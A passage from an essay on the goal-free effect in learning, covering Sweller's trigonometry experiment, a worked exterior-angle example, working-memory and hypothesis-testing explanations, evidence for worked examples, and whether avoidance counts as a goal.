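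Sweller later ran a similar experiment in which 24 students aged 15 and 16 at a school in Sydney solved six trigonometry problems. Half had to find a particular side, and the other half had to find as many sides as they could. When asked to reproduce earlier problems and solutions from memory, the students without a particular target made fewer mistakes. Researchers call this the goal-free effect.

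A simpler problem shows how it might work. Suppose two angles of a triangle are 50° and 60°, and someone extends one side beyond the third corner. A student who has to find the angle between the extension and the next side may work backwards:

1. To get the outside angle, I need the third angle of the triangle.
2. To get the third angle, I need to subtract the other two from 180°, which gives 70°.
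3. Now I can go back to the outside angle, which is 180° − 70° = 110°.

The General Problem Solver worked this way. A student who does the same has to keep in mind the target, the present position, the difference between them and any unfinished steps. A student asked to find as many angles as possible only has to work out what follows from the angles they know. They get 70° and then 110°, and have more attention left to notice that 110° is also 50° + 60°. In every triangle, an exterior angle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles.

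Sweller attributes this to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few things that a person is thinking about at the moment. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* gives the example of solving (a + b)/c = d for a. A beginner has to consider all the symbols and the results of each possible move at once, which may be more than working memory can hold.

Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak (1996) suggested a different explanation, that people without a specific target are more likely to test hypotheses. Their participants learned to control a simulated tank of sea creatures by changing conditions such as the temperature. People who had a specific target from the start reached it about as well as the others, but learned less about how the tank worked and did worse when the target changed. Both explanations could be right, since testing hypotheses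 also takes attention.

Sweller's group of 24 was very small, but the finding doesn't rest on that study alone. *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems* (2024) reports that researchers have tested each of the teaching methods based on Sweller's theory in several randomised trials. It also says that learning by problem solving is slow, and that students who study worked solutions do better on later tests than those who solve the same problems themselves. So removing the target may help students who have to work alone, but showing them what to do may help more.

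The method also needs a problem with few possible moves, such as finding the angles in a triangle. If the sad person tried to discover whatever they could about their mood, they could go on for years, and most of what they found wouldn't help.

"Goal-free" students do have a goal in the broad sense, because they are trying to find every angle and can stop when they have. The avoidance experiments don't settle whether wanting "not this" counts as having a goal either, because the researchers decided beforehand to call avoidance a kind of goal. If people do badly when they try to avoid something, that could mean that a negative want is a bad goal or that it isn't a goal. Most of the avoidance goals in these studies were also much more definite than wanting not to be sad. For example, a student who doesn't want to neglect the piano knows to sit down and practise.
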